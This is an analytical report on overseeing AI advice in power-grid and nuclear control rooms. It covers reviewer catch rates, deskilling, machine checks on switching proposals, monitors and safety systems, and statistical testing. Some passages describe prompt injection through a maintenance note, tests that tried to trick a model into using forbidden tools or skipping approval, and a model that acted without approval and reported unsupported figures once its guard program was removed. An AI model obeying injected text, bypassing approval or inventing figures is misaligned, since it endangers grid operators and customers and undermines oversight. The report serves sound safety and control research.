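The Halden project in Norway has studied nuclear operators in realistic simulators for decades. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes one experiment in which participants followed an emergency procedure on a screen. For each step, software checked the plant's readings and displayed a green tick if the required condition was met or a red cross if it wasn't. The researchers then introduced two kinds of error, a green tick for an unmet condition and a red cross for a met one.

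The participants noticed the false crosses but not the false ticks. A false cross interrupts the procedure, so people look for the reason, while a false tick lets them continue. People reading CAISO's nightly report are probably also more likely to notice false alarms than missed mistakes.

The participants in the original study were at a training center and weren't licensed operators. In a follow-up study at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and caught the false ticks. Bye attributes this to a way of working that the plant had written into its rules and trained its crews to follow. Bye gives no catch rates, and a simulator exercise may make people more careful than usual. Still, this is the most encouraging result for human review, because it suggests that an organization can teach people to check a machine that is nearly always right.

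The checking takes effort, though. Bye cites a study in which computerized procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload, mainly because of the steps the supervisor had to confirm, and asks what would happen in more complex situations. In another Halden study, crews rated higher for thinking as a team diagnosed a complex accident faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time, but there was almost no correlation in a textbook version of the accident. An AI adviser that disrupted how the crew talked to each other might therefore do little harm on an ordinary day but much more in an emergency.

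Machine advice can also help operators. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 Halden experiment in which operators diagnosed faults better with a program that applied fixed rules to the symptoms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports two later experiments with licensed crews, which found benefits from showing operators what the plant's local automation was doing. The workings of such automation, such as controllers and interlocks, are much easier to display accurately than an LLM's.

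None of these experiments involved a language model, but Halden's newer work is closer to the problem. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes experiments on failures in which the automation works as designed but receives bad data from a faulty sensor, or in which it keeps operators from seeing that a component is broken. The project's research program also covers decisions made under uncertainty with decision aids, according to OECD NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*.

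### How far the medical evidence carries over

The medical trials are good evidence that even experts and people trained in AI can miss a machine's plausible errors. This is probably true of engineers too, since the problem doesn't seem specific to medicine. But a utility's operators won't necessarily miss half of a model's errors just because radiologists did.

In one respect, the trials may make human review look better than it would be in practice. The researchers planted errors in 30 to 50 percent of the test cases, and a utility would never deploy a model that was wrong that often. Reviewers who see many errors may become suspicious, while those who see one error in 50 items may stop looking.

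In other ways, control room operators are better placed to catch errors than the physicians in Pakistan were. The physicians worked through invented cases, so they could not examine a patient or order another test. An operator can check another meter, run a simulation or call the utility that owns the line, and usually works with colleagues. The operator also finds out fairly soon whether the advice worked.

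The analysts who review outage cards are more like the physicians. They compare one text with another, partly from memory, and a mistake may not show up until the outage begins. The same is true of engineers who check a draft licensing document. The medical evidence therefore applies better to this desk work than to a crew handling an overload.

Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have been of little use in predicting how operators will perform. Those models were developed for their own field, so a percentage from a mammogram study is unlikely to predict operators' performance any better.

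### Two missed errors a night

A company can still calculate what a given catch rate would mean. The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

missed errors = items × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model reviews 500 items a night and gets 2 percent of them wrong, and analysts catch 80 percent of its errors. These figures are invented, although CAISO handles about 500 outage requests a day. The model makes 10 errors a night and the analysts miss 2 of them, or about 730 a year. If the analysts caught only 44 percent, like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would miss 5.6 errors a night, or about 2,000 a year.

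A single catch rate also hides which errors get through. The same 80 percent could come from a mixture like this one:

| Type of error | Errors per night | Share caught | Missed per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 7 | 95% | 0.35 |
| Plausible | 3 | 45% | 1.65 |
| All | 10 | 80% | 2.00 |

Plausible errors are less than a third of the model's mistakes but more than four fifths of those that reach the grid studies. If the company buys a better model that makes only one obvious error a night but still makes three plausible ones, total errors fall by 60 percent, from 10 to 4, but missed errors fall by only 15 percent, from 2 to 1.7. If the analysts then check less carefully because they so rarely find anything, and catch only 20 percent of the plausible errors, about 2.5 errors get through each night, which is more than with the old model.

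Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct answers. If the analysts in the original example wrongly changed 1 percent of the 490 correct items, they would add 4.9 errors to the 2 they missed. The total of 6.9 is still better than the 10 errors the model would have made alone. If they wrongly changed 2 percent, the total would be 11.8, and the company would do better without their review. This is one way a person and an AI system can do worse together than the AI alone. It becomes more likely as the model improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly change.

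Whether two missed errors a night is acceptable depends partly on how many errors people make without the model. If analysts working alone made a mistake on 1 item in 100, they would leave 5 errors a night, and the model with its reviewers would be an improvement. If they made a mistake on 1 in 1,000, they would leave one error every two nights, and the model with its reviewers would leave four times as many. A company that has never measured its staff's error rate can't tell whether the model would reduce errors or add to them.

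People who assess nuclear plant risk do a similar calculation when they decide how much credit to give for one person catching another's mistake. They can't just multiply the two failure rates, because whatever caused the first mistake may also cause the second. Bye calls this dependency a still difficult question. The same problem applies to a model and its reviewer. An engineer's misleading note on an outage card could fool both, and the reviewer's average catch rate would then greatly overstate the chance of catching the error on that card.

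### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

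A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

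The study wasn't a randomized comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, doing almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully. The largest drops were at the two centers with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be unusually good results returning to normal.

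The detection rate with AI also suggests that more than skill changed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, lower than the rate without AI in the first period. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the software should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But a different mix of patients or a faster pace would also lower the rates both with and without AI.

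A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before using the AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while using the AI but showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

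The Norwegian result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. The Polish study estimated a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, also with a wide margin of error. The two studies used different software and counted different growths. Taken together, they don't settle whether a few months of AI use weakens a doctor's unaided skill.

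Operators may face a greater risk than these doctors, who kept doing colonoscopies throughout. Someone who reviews a model's switching recommendations may go years without working one out from scratch. The colonoscopy studies don't cover a gap that long, and they tested whether doctors could still find growths themselves, not whether they could spot the software's mistakes.

### What a careful review would involve

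A company that wanted its staff to catch more errors in outage cards could organize the review as follows:

1. An analyst reads the card and writes down any problems before seeing the model's findings.
2. The analyst opens the findings and checks each one against its source, such as the operating procedure.
3. For outages where a mistake would do serious harm, a second analyst reviews the card without seeing the first one's conclusions.
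4. A supervisor regularly inserts cards with known errors and counts how many the analysts catch.
5. The company limits how many cards each analyst reviews in a shift.
6. Analysts regularly do a full review without the model.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and even the first one is disputed. A researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including physicians, deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 physicians and found no significant difference in overall scores between those who saw the AI's opinion first (85 percent) and those who gave their own first (82 percent). Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first on the final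 diagnosis and next steps.

These results may be compatible. The AI in that trial did at least as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. Forming a view first should help mainly when the advice is wrong, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors to test that. Forming a view first also uses up much of the time the model was meant to save, so it makes more sense for the few outages that could cause serious trouble.

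In the same trial, when physicians entered their three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three in 48 percent of the sampled cases, compared with only 3 percent when the AI went first. A model given the operator's opinion may repeat it, and the operator would mistake this for confirmation. The software should withhold the operator's notes until the model has answered.

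The best evidence for checking sources is the Halden crew that checked every tick against the plant's readings. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that a link to the exact clause would help. Reading the model's explanation is not a substitute because, according to the same review, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that doesn't show that people caught more errors.

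A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two analysts each catch 80 percent of errors independently, together they miss 4 percent, or 0.4 a night in the invented example. If both find plausible errors as hard to catch as the table assumes, about 0.9 a night get through. The benefit could be smaller still if they discuss the card first or the second analyst sees the first one's approval.

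Independence is hard to maintain even when it is someone's job. Nuclear crews may include a shift technical advisor, who is supposed to give an independent view. Bye reports that the advisor didn't improve crews' general performance in a Halden study, plausibly because the advisor worked as part of the team and took on tasks from the supervisor. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew by video from another room.

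The second opinion can also come from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The margin of error is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. Still, it is evidence that a warning about a particular answer can improve review, at least when the other models don't share the error.

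Planting errors is the only one of these practices that measures a company's own catch rate. The medical trials show that the method is practical, but they used it to measure review, not to improve it. A company would need a fair number of test cards to get a precise estimate. If analysts caught 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. With 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71 to 87 percent. The planted errors would also have to be as plausible as the model's real ones, because obvious errors, such as a misspelled substation name, would inflate the catch rate. The supervisor should also count objections to correct cards, because an analyst who objected to everything would catch every error.

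The experiments offer little guidance on how many items one person can review well. CAISO's analysts spent 40 hours on some 500 requests, or just under five minutes per request. If a company used its new model to cut the total to 10 hours, an analyst would have little more than a minute per card, hardly enough time to open the source. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case. A company could set its limit by comparing how many planted errors analysts catch on light and heavy nights.

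The company could also reduce the load by dividing the work, so that the model checks every card for missing entries and people study the outages that interact. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. Nobody would review the model's share, so the company would have to give it tasks where errors do little harm.

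Some indirect evidence supports drills without the tool. *Digital I&C Safety Assurance and Human Performance* (Bye, Gran and colleagues) describes a Halden experiment in which crews had to switch from digital screens to traditional control panels in the middle of a scenario and performed no worse. Two of the three crews considered such a switch fairly unproblematic, given enough training. But the crews lost only a familiar display, whereas operators who lose a language model also lose help with some of their reasoning.

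In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, which is far more unaided practice than any utility is likely to schedule. If they lost skill anyway, occasional drills may not be enough to prevent the same loss in utility staff. Drills would at least show how many mistakes the staff make without the model.

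## What can machine checks and test records prove?

Human reviewers miss many plausible errors, so a company may also want ordinary software to check a model's proposals before anyone acts on them. The company can also test the whole system many times and count the failures. A check can prove that a proposal obeys written rules, and a test record can put an upper bound on the failure rate. Their value depends on whether the rules cover the real hazards and whether the tests resemble real use.

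### Checking a switching proposal

Suppose the line from Bryn Mawr to Plymouth Meeting is carrying 210 megavolt-amperes and its limit is 190 (both numbers are hypothetical). An agent proposes opening the breaker at Plymouth Meeting that PJM lists for this overload. Conventional software could test the proposal in six steps:

1. Read the proposal in a fixed format, such as "open" followed by one breaker's identifier, and discard anything that doesn't fit.
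2. Reject it if the breaker isn't on the list for this line or is already open, or if the agent has used up its allowed number of actions.
3. Reject it if the grid data is more than a minute old.
4. Simulate the grid with the breaker open. The flow on the line should fall to about 180.
5. Compare every flow and voltage with its limit, then repeat the simulation with each other line or generator out of service in turn.
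6. If the proposal passes, send it to the operator with the results. If it fails, send no command and tell the operator which test it failed.

The operator still has to call PECO, because nothing in these steps shows whether PECO agrees.

The fixed format and the list also protect against tampering. If an attacker hid an instruction in a maintenance note and the agent proposed a breaker that isn't on the list, the software would reject the proposal. The software checks only the breaker's name, so the agent's reasons wouldn't affect the result.

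Rejecting a bad proposal is safe only if something else deals with the overload. If an agent spends four minutes on three rejected proposals, the operator has 11 of the original 15 minutes left. A utility would therefore need a deadline after which the operator stops waiting for the agent, works from PJM's list by hand and, if necessary, orders the utility to cut off customers.

### Three prototypes on simulated grids

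Utilities sometimes switch off power lines in extreme weather to keep them from starting wildfires. Switching off a few more lines can then help the rest of the grid serve more customers, for the same reason that it can relieve an overload. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to propose up to three additional lines to switch off. Their test grid was a standard research model with 118 connection points (buses) and 186 lines.

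Chehade and Zhu first trained a language model to imitate an optimization program that used a simplified "DC" calculation, which ignores voltage. They then trained it on 440 pairs of plans, using a full "AC" calculation to determine which plan in each pair gave better voltages. Software rejected any answer that broke the required format, opened a line that was already off, or opened too many lines.

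Before this training, the AC calculation found no solution for half of the model's plans, which often means that the grid couldn't operate that way. Afterwards, the share fell below 10%. A simple neural network that learned from the same optimization program failed even less often, although it occasionally chose a very expensive plan. The language model had better typical voltages in the scenarios that all the trained systems could solve, but it isn't clearly the best tool for a task with such structured inputs and outputs.

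The AC calculation is optional, so a company that skipped it to save time could approve a plan that violates voltage limits. If no plan passes the checks, the system does nothing, which is a sensible default on a stable grid but would leave an overloaded line heating up.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant for the Greek transmission grid. It works with a digital twin, a computer model of the grid that uses real measurements, with 35 buses and 46 lines. The language model can only request one of nine approved tools or give a final answer. A separate program between the model and the digital twin enforces four rules:

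- Only approved tools run.
- No request takes more than a set number of steps, normally five.
- No action with side effects runs until an operator approves it.
- Every number in the results comes from the digital twin or the operator's request, never from the language model.

To enforce the last rule, the program labels each result F1, F2 and so on. The model writes the label, and the program replaces it with the number, unit and time. If the model types a number itself, the program shows a standard summary instead of the model's answer. An invented figure like GPT-4o's 100 var of reactive power would not reach the operator.

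The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models small enough for a utility to run on its own computers. The 118 test tasks included attempts to trick the model into using a forbidden tool or skipping approval. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the program, one of the models went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and only 39 percent of that model's answers contained numbers that the digital twin supported. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds.

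The rules are ordinary code and don't depend on what the model writes, which makes this perfect score less surprising. The runs mainly tested that code for bugs. The only actions that needed approval were a simulation and two kinds of forecast, so the assistant never had control of a breaker.

The language model's own work was less reliable. In a separate set of 590 runs with the main model, the assistant completed 93.7 percent of the tasks. But when Mylonas and colleagues replaced the model with a program that interpreted requests by fixed rules, success on routine questions fell from 92.5 to 77.4 percent.

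*LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that was trained with the help of a language model and a human expert but runs without either. The system chooses the output and voltage of each generator every hour. During training, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored these choices against operating rules written in plain language. The expert corrected scores that looked wrong, for instance when the model had underrated a serious violation.

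| How the system learned | Limits broken, 30-bus grid | Limits broken, 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from physics and cost only | 7.41% | 9.61% |
| Language model's scores added | 4.26% | 9.33% |
| Expert corrections added | 2.53% | 8.29% |

The percentages are shares of all the line, bus and generator limits in the test. Expert correction helped on both grids, but the test covered only ten simulated days, and the differences on the larger grid are small enough that chance could explain them. On the smaller grid, the safest version cost about 6 percent more to run than the one that learned without the language model.

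Even that version broke one limit in 40, so a utility would have to check every setting the version chose before using it, as it would check a language model's proposal. With better training, fewer proposals fail the check, but the check is still necessary.

### Errors that pass every check

In 11 of the 590 runs with the Greek assistant, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong settings for a routine question and reported genuine figures that didn't answer it. All 11 answers still passed all four rules. In five, the model fetched a similar but incorrect set of data, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand. Three answers were for the neighboring hour, two were for the neighboring day, and one gave the wrong number of notifications.

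The answers also named their source and time, so an operator who looked closely could have caught these errors. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators catch such errors.

A switching proposal can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent confuses the overloaded line with a similarly named line, and finds a breaker that would relieve the second one. If the software takes the line's name from the agent, it will look up the wrong list, simulate the wrong remedy and find no problem. It should take the name from the alarm and confirm that the flow on that line falls.

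Old data can also pass the checks. A time stamp shows when a reading arrived, but a stuck sensor may send the same value every few seconds with a new time stamp each time. The simulation would then calculate correctly from readings that no longer match the grid.

The simulator may also leave out part of the physics. The Greek digital twin, like any power-flow program, calculates only steady conditions. It also divides the total measured demand equally among its 20 loads. That is good enough to test the four rules, but the flow it calculates on a particular line could be far from the real flow.

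Hazards that nobody thought of are the hardest to check for. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a program whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and were sure they had succeeded. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. On a grid, a repair crew might be standing next to the equipment that the agent proposes to switch, and a power-flow program would not detect the danger because none of its limits cover it.

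*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, points out that a safety claim is relative to the assumptions and model behind the analysis. For the overloaded line, passing the check means that opening the breaker is acceptable if the data is current, the simulator is adequate and the list of hazards is complete. Somebody has to be responsible for checking those three conditions. They change more slowly than the power flows, so an engineer can review them outside an emergency.

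### Resting the safety claim on conventional systems

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, engineers may be able to design the plant so that they don't need that proof. Bye (2026) makes this argument for nuclear power in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. AI developers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 percent of the time, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Bye suggests that where conventional systems work in parallel with the AI, "the safety claim may rest upon the traditional systems, not the AI".

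Bye draws on *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which illustrates the idea with a car. The car's cruise control can use AI to drive more smoothly because a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI makes a mistake, the ride may be uncomfortable, but the collision system still brakes.

Many industrial plants already have a separate safety system, such as the one that shuts down a reactor. Winther and Fredriksen would let AI control such a plant while a monitor checks the results. If the AI performs badly, the monitor returns control to the old controller. If that doesn't help, the safety system shuts the plant down. Engineers must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system, but they don't have to prove that the AI makes good decisions.

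Without a separate safety system, they would have to prove much more:

1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old controller from doing so.

Whether the monitor can switch controllers in time depends on how quickly the plant can become unsafe. It has plenty of time if a tank takes an hour to overflow, but almost none if a power line short-circuits.

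*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design for a hydrogen refueling site that follows the same principle. A conventional controller runs the emergency shutdown, which doesn't depend on the AI. The AI helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that in a plant with a separate safety system, bad AI is mainly a reliability problem, because it causes unnecessary shutdowns rather than accidents. This is true only as long as the safety system rarely has to act. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the relevant formula, which in plain words is

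accidents per year = times per year the safety system must act × chance that it fails

In Lundteigen's example, a safety system that has to act once a year and fails once in 200 times allows one accident every 200 years. If a badly behaved AI made it act ten times a year, the same safety system would allow roughly one accident every 20 years. The monitor and the old controller are there partly to prevent this.

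The argument also fits a reactor better than a grid. A reactor that has shut down is safe as long as its cooling continues. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power to neighboring lines, which may then overload too. Relays can protect equipment from an AI agent's bad decision, but they can't guarantee that customers keep their power.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also treat AI as an untrusted component that needs an external check. They believe systems built mainly around a language model can't be dependable without one, but that the check will often need AI too. Although a power-flow program can test a switching proposal, no conventional program can tell whether a summary of an accident report has left out the most important sentence.

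Bye wants human oversight wherever AI can directly affect the plant, even when the plant also has conventional protection, and warns about links between systems that seem separate. If engineers use AI to plan maintenance, a bad plan could leave a fault in the safety system meant to protect the plant from AI's mistakes. The fault might stay hidden until the plant needs to shut down.

### How many trials it takes

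IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems, limits how often a safety function may fail, depending on the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that have to act less than once a year on average, the limit applies to the chance that the function fails when needed.

A company could try to show that a system meets such a limit by testing it repeatedly. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a system that failed at exactly that rate should have no more than a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

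(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate below 1 in 100, the exact formula gives 299 trials. For 1 in 10,000, it gives 29,956, or about 30,000.

The table combines the limits that Lundteigen lists with Ladkin's figures for the number of trials. The trials show only that a system meets the weaker end of each range.

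| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

If one trial fails, a company needs 473 trials instead of 299 to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the figure Bye mentions, would take about three million trials without a failure.

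Normal operation can't supply numbers like these for a function that rarely acts. If a plant needs to shut down once a year, collecting the evidence for SIL 2 would take 300 years. A hundred identical plants could collect it in three years, but most of the evidence would have to come from simulated emergencies.

A language model with 300 correct answers in a row would not qualify for a SIL 2 rating. The SIL limits apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors and valves, and Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no such limits for software alone. The standard also has detailed requirements for how engineers design, document and maintain the system.

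According to Lundteigen, the current edition, from 2010, doesn't permit AI in safety functions. An AI system has no explicit specification to test it against, because its training data largely determines what it does. Engineers can't review it line by line, and it may behave unexpectedly. Engineers raised similar objections in the 1980s, when programmable controllers were starting to replace hardwired relays in safety systems, but they later found ways to use the controllers safely. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a document in 2024 on how safety functions might use AI, and are now developing it into a standard.

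### When a clean record stops counting

The formula assumes that future cases will be like the tested ones. Ladkin shows how strict this condition is with the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred during testing but sometimes occurs at a new site, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. A language model accepts any text, so it can receive far more unusual inputs than a controller with a few sensors. For example, an engineer might use an abbreviation that never appeared in the tests.

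The trials must also be independent. If the 1,416 runs of the Greek assistant were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that it breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 470 runs. But the runs repeated 118 tasks with only 87 different wordings. Counting each wording once raises the limit to about 1 in 29. Mylonas and colleagues caution that repeated tasks aren't independent samples of live operation.

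Ladkin's conditions are easier to meet when software starts from the same state each time. An agent that keeps notes from earlier conversations starts from a different state, so a mistake on Monday could affect its advice on Tuesday. A utility that wants a meaningful record should start each case with a fresh session.

Someone also has to notice every failure for the record to be complete. If staff notice only half of a model's errors, about the share reviewers caught in some experiments, 299 answers with no recorded error show only that the error rate is below about 2 percent. Test cases with known answers avoid this problem.

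A new version of the model is a different system, so the count of clean trials starts again. A utility with 2,000 clean trials of the old version can't add them to the new version's trials unless it can show that the update doesn't affect the task. Showing this is difficult when retraining may have changed billions of numbers inside the model. Conventional safety systems face a milder version of this rule. Lundteigen explains that engineers may have to revisit the original hazard analysis after changing a single set point.

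A utility can retest a new version overnight by running it on a saved set of simulated overloads. But if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes, those cases are no longer a fair test, and the engineers need new ones. They also need new cases when the grid changes. After a large data center opens nearby, for example, future overloads may not resemble last year's.

Winther and Fredriksen conclude that testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical AI requires. Researchers demonstrated the same limit for ordinary software in 1993. Testing can still provide good evidence for tasks where a failure rate of 1 in 100 would be acceptable.

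### Matching oversight to the task

No agency or standard combines all these points into one rule, so the scheme below is an inference from the evidence on models, reviewers and machine checks. An engineer who knows a particular plant might reasonably set its boundaries differently. The scheme depends on how much harm an error could do, whether someone could undo it, how much time there is to catch it, and how much of the result software can check.

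If an error wastes a few minutes or is easy to reverse, the company can let the model do the work and have someone check a sample. If an error could do serious harm and there is time to think, a person should decide after software has tested the proposal. If the danger develops faster than a person can respond, conventional automation should act without waiting for a language model.

| Task | Serious error | Can someone undo it? | Time to catch it | What software can check | Who should decide |
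|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | A worker follows an outdated procedure | Yes, until the work starts | Usually hours or more | Whether the quoted clause exists and is current | The worker, after opening the source |
| Outage review | A grid study leaves out a limit | Usually, until the outage begins | Hours to months | Missing entries and unknown equipment names | An analyst, except for incomplete forms |
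| Switching advice | The switching overloads another line | Often, within minutes | 5 to 15 minutes | Flows and voltages after switching | The operator, after a simulation |
| Emergency shutdown | The plant doesn't shut down | No | Milliseconds to seconds | Too little in the time available | A conventional safety system |

Nobody needs to approve each document search. The main risk is still that the results leave out a relevant document. The company could test for this with questions whose answers its engineers already know, and repeat the test whenever the search system or the collection changes.

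Outage review is the easiest task to build a record on, because CAISO alone handles hundreds of requests every day. At their usual pace, its analysts would need about 24 hours to recheck 300 of them from scratch. If the model did well on requests with missing entries, the company could let it return those automatically. Analysts should keep reviewing outages that affect each other, because a check for missing entries can't show that two complete forms conflict.

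Switching advice has the best machine check of the four tasks, since a simulation tests the result of the action. The operator should still approve it for now, because the simulation leaves out PECO's wishes and the crew near the breaker. When flow exceeds the load dump rating, the operator has only five minutes to respond and shouldn't wait for the model.

A utility could consider letting the agent operate a short list of breakers without approval, limited to those that operators can quickly close again. It would need a fixed version of the model, a simulation that includes the loss of another line, and at least 299 independent overloads without a serious error. Even that record would be consistent with a failure rate of just under 1 in 100. At that rate, the agent might make a serious mistake every two years on a grid with 50 such overloads a year. The utility would have to decide whether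 that was better than its operators' own record, and whether a conventional program with the same list would work as well.

In an emergency shutdown, a language model should have no part in the decision and no way to delay it. It also should not advise operators to override the safety system, which the operators at Three Mile Island did. Once the plant is stable, a model could help the staff work out which alarm came first.
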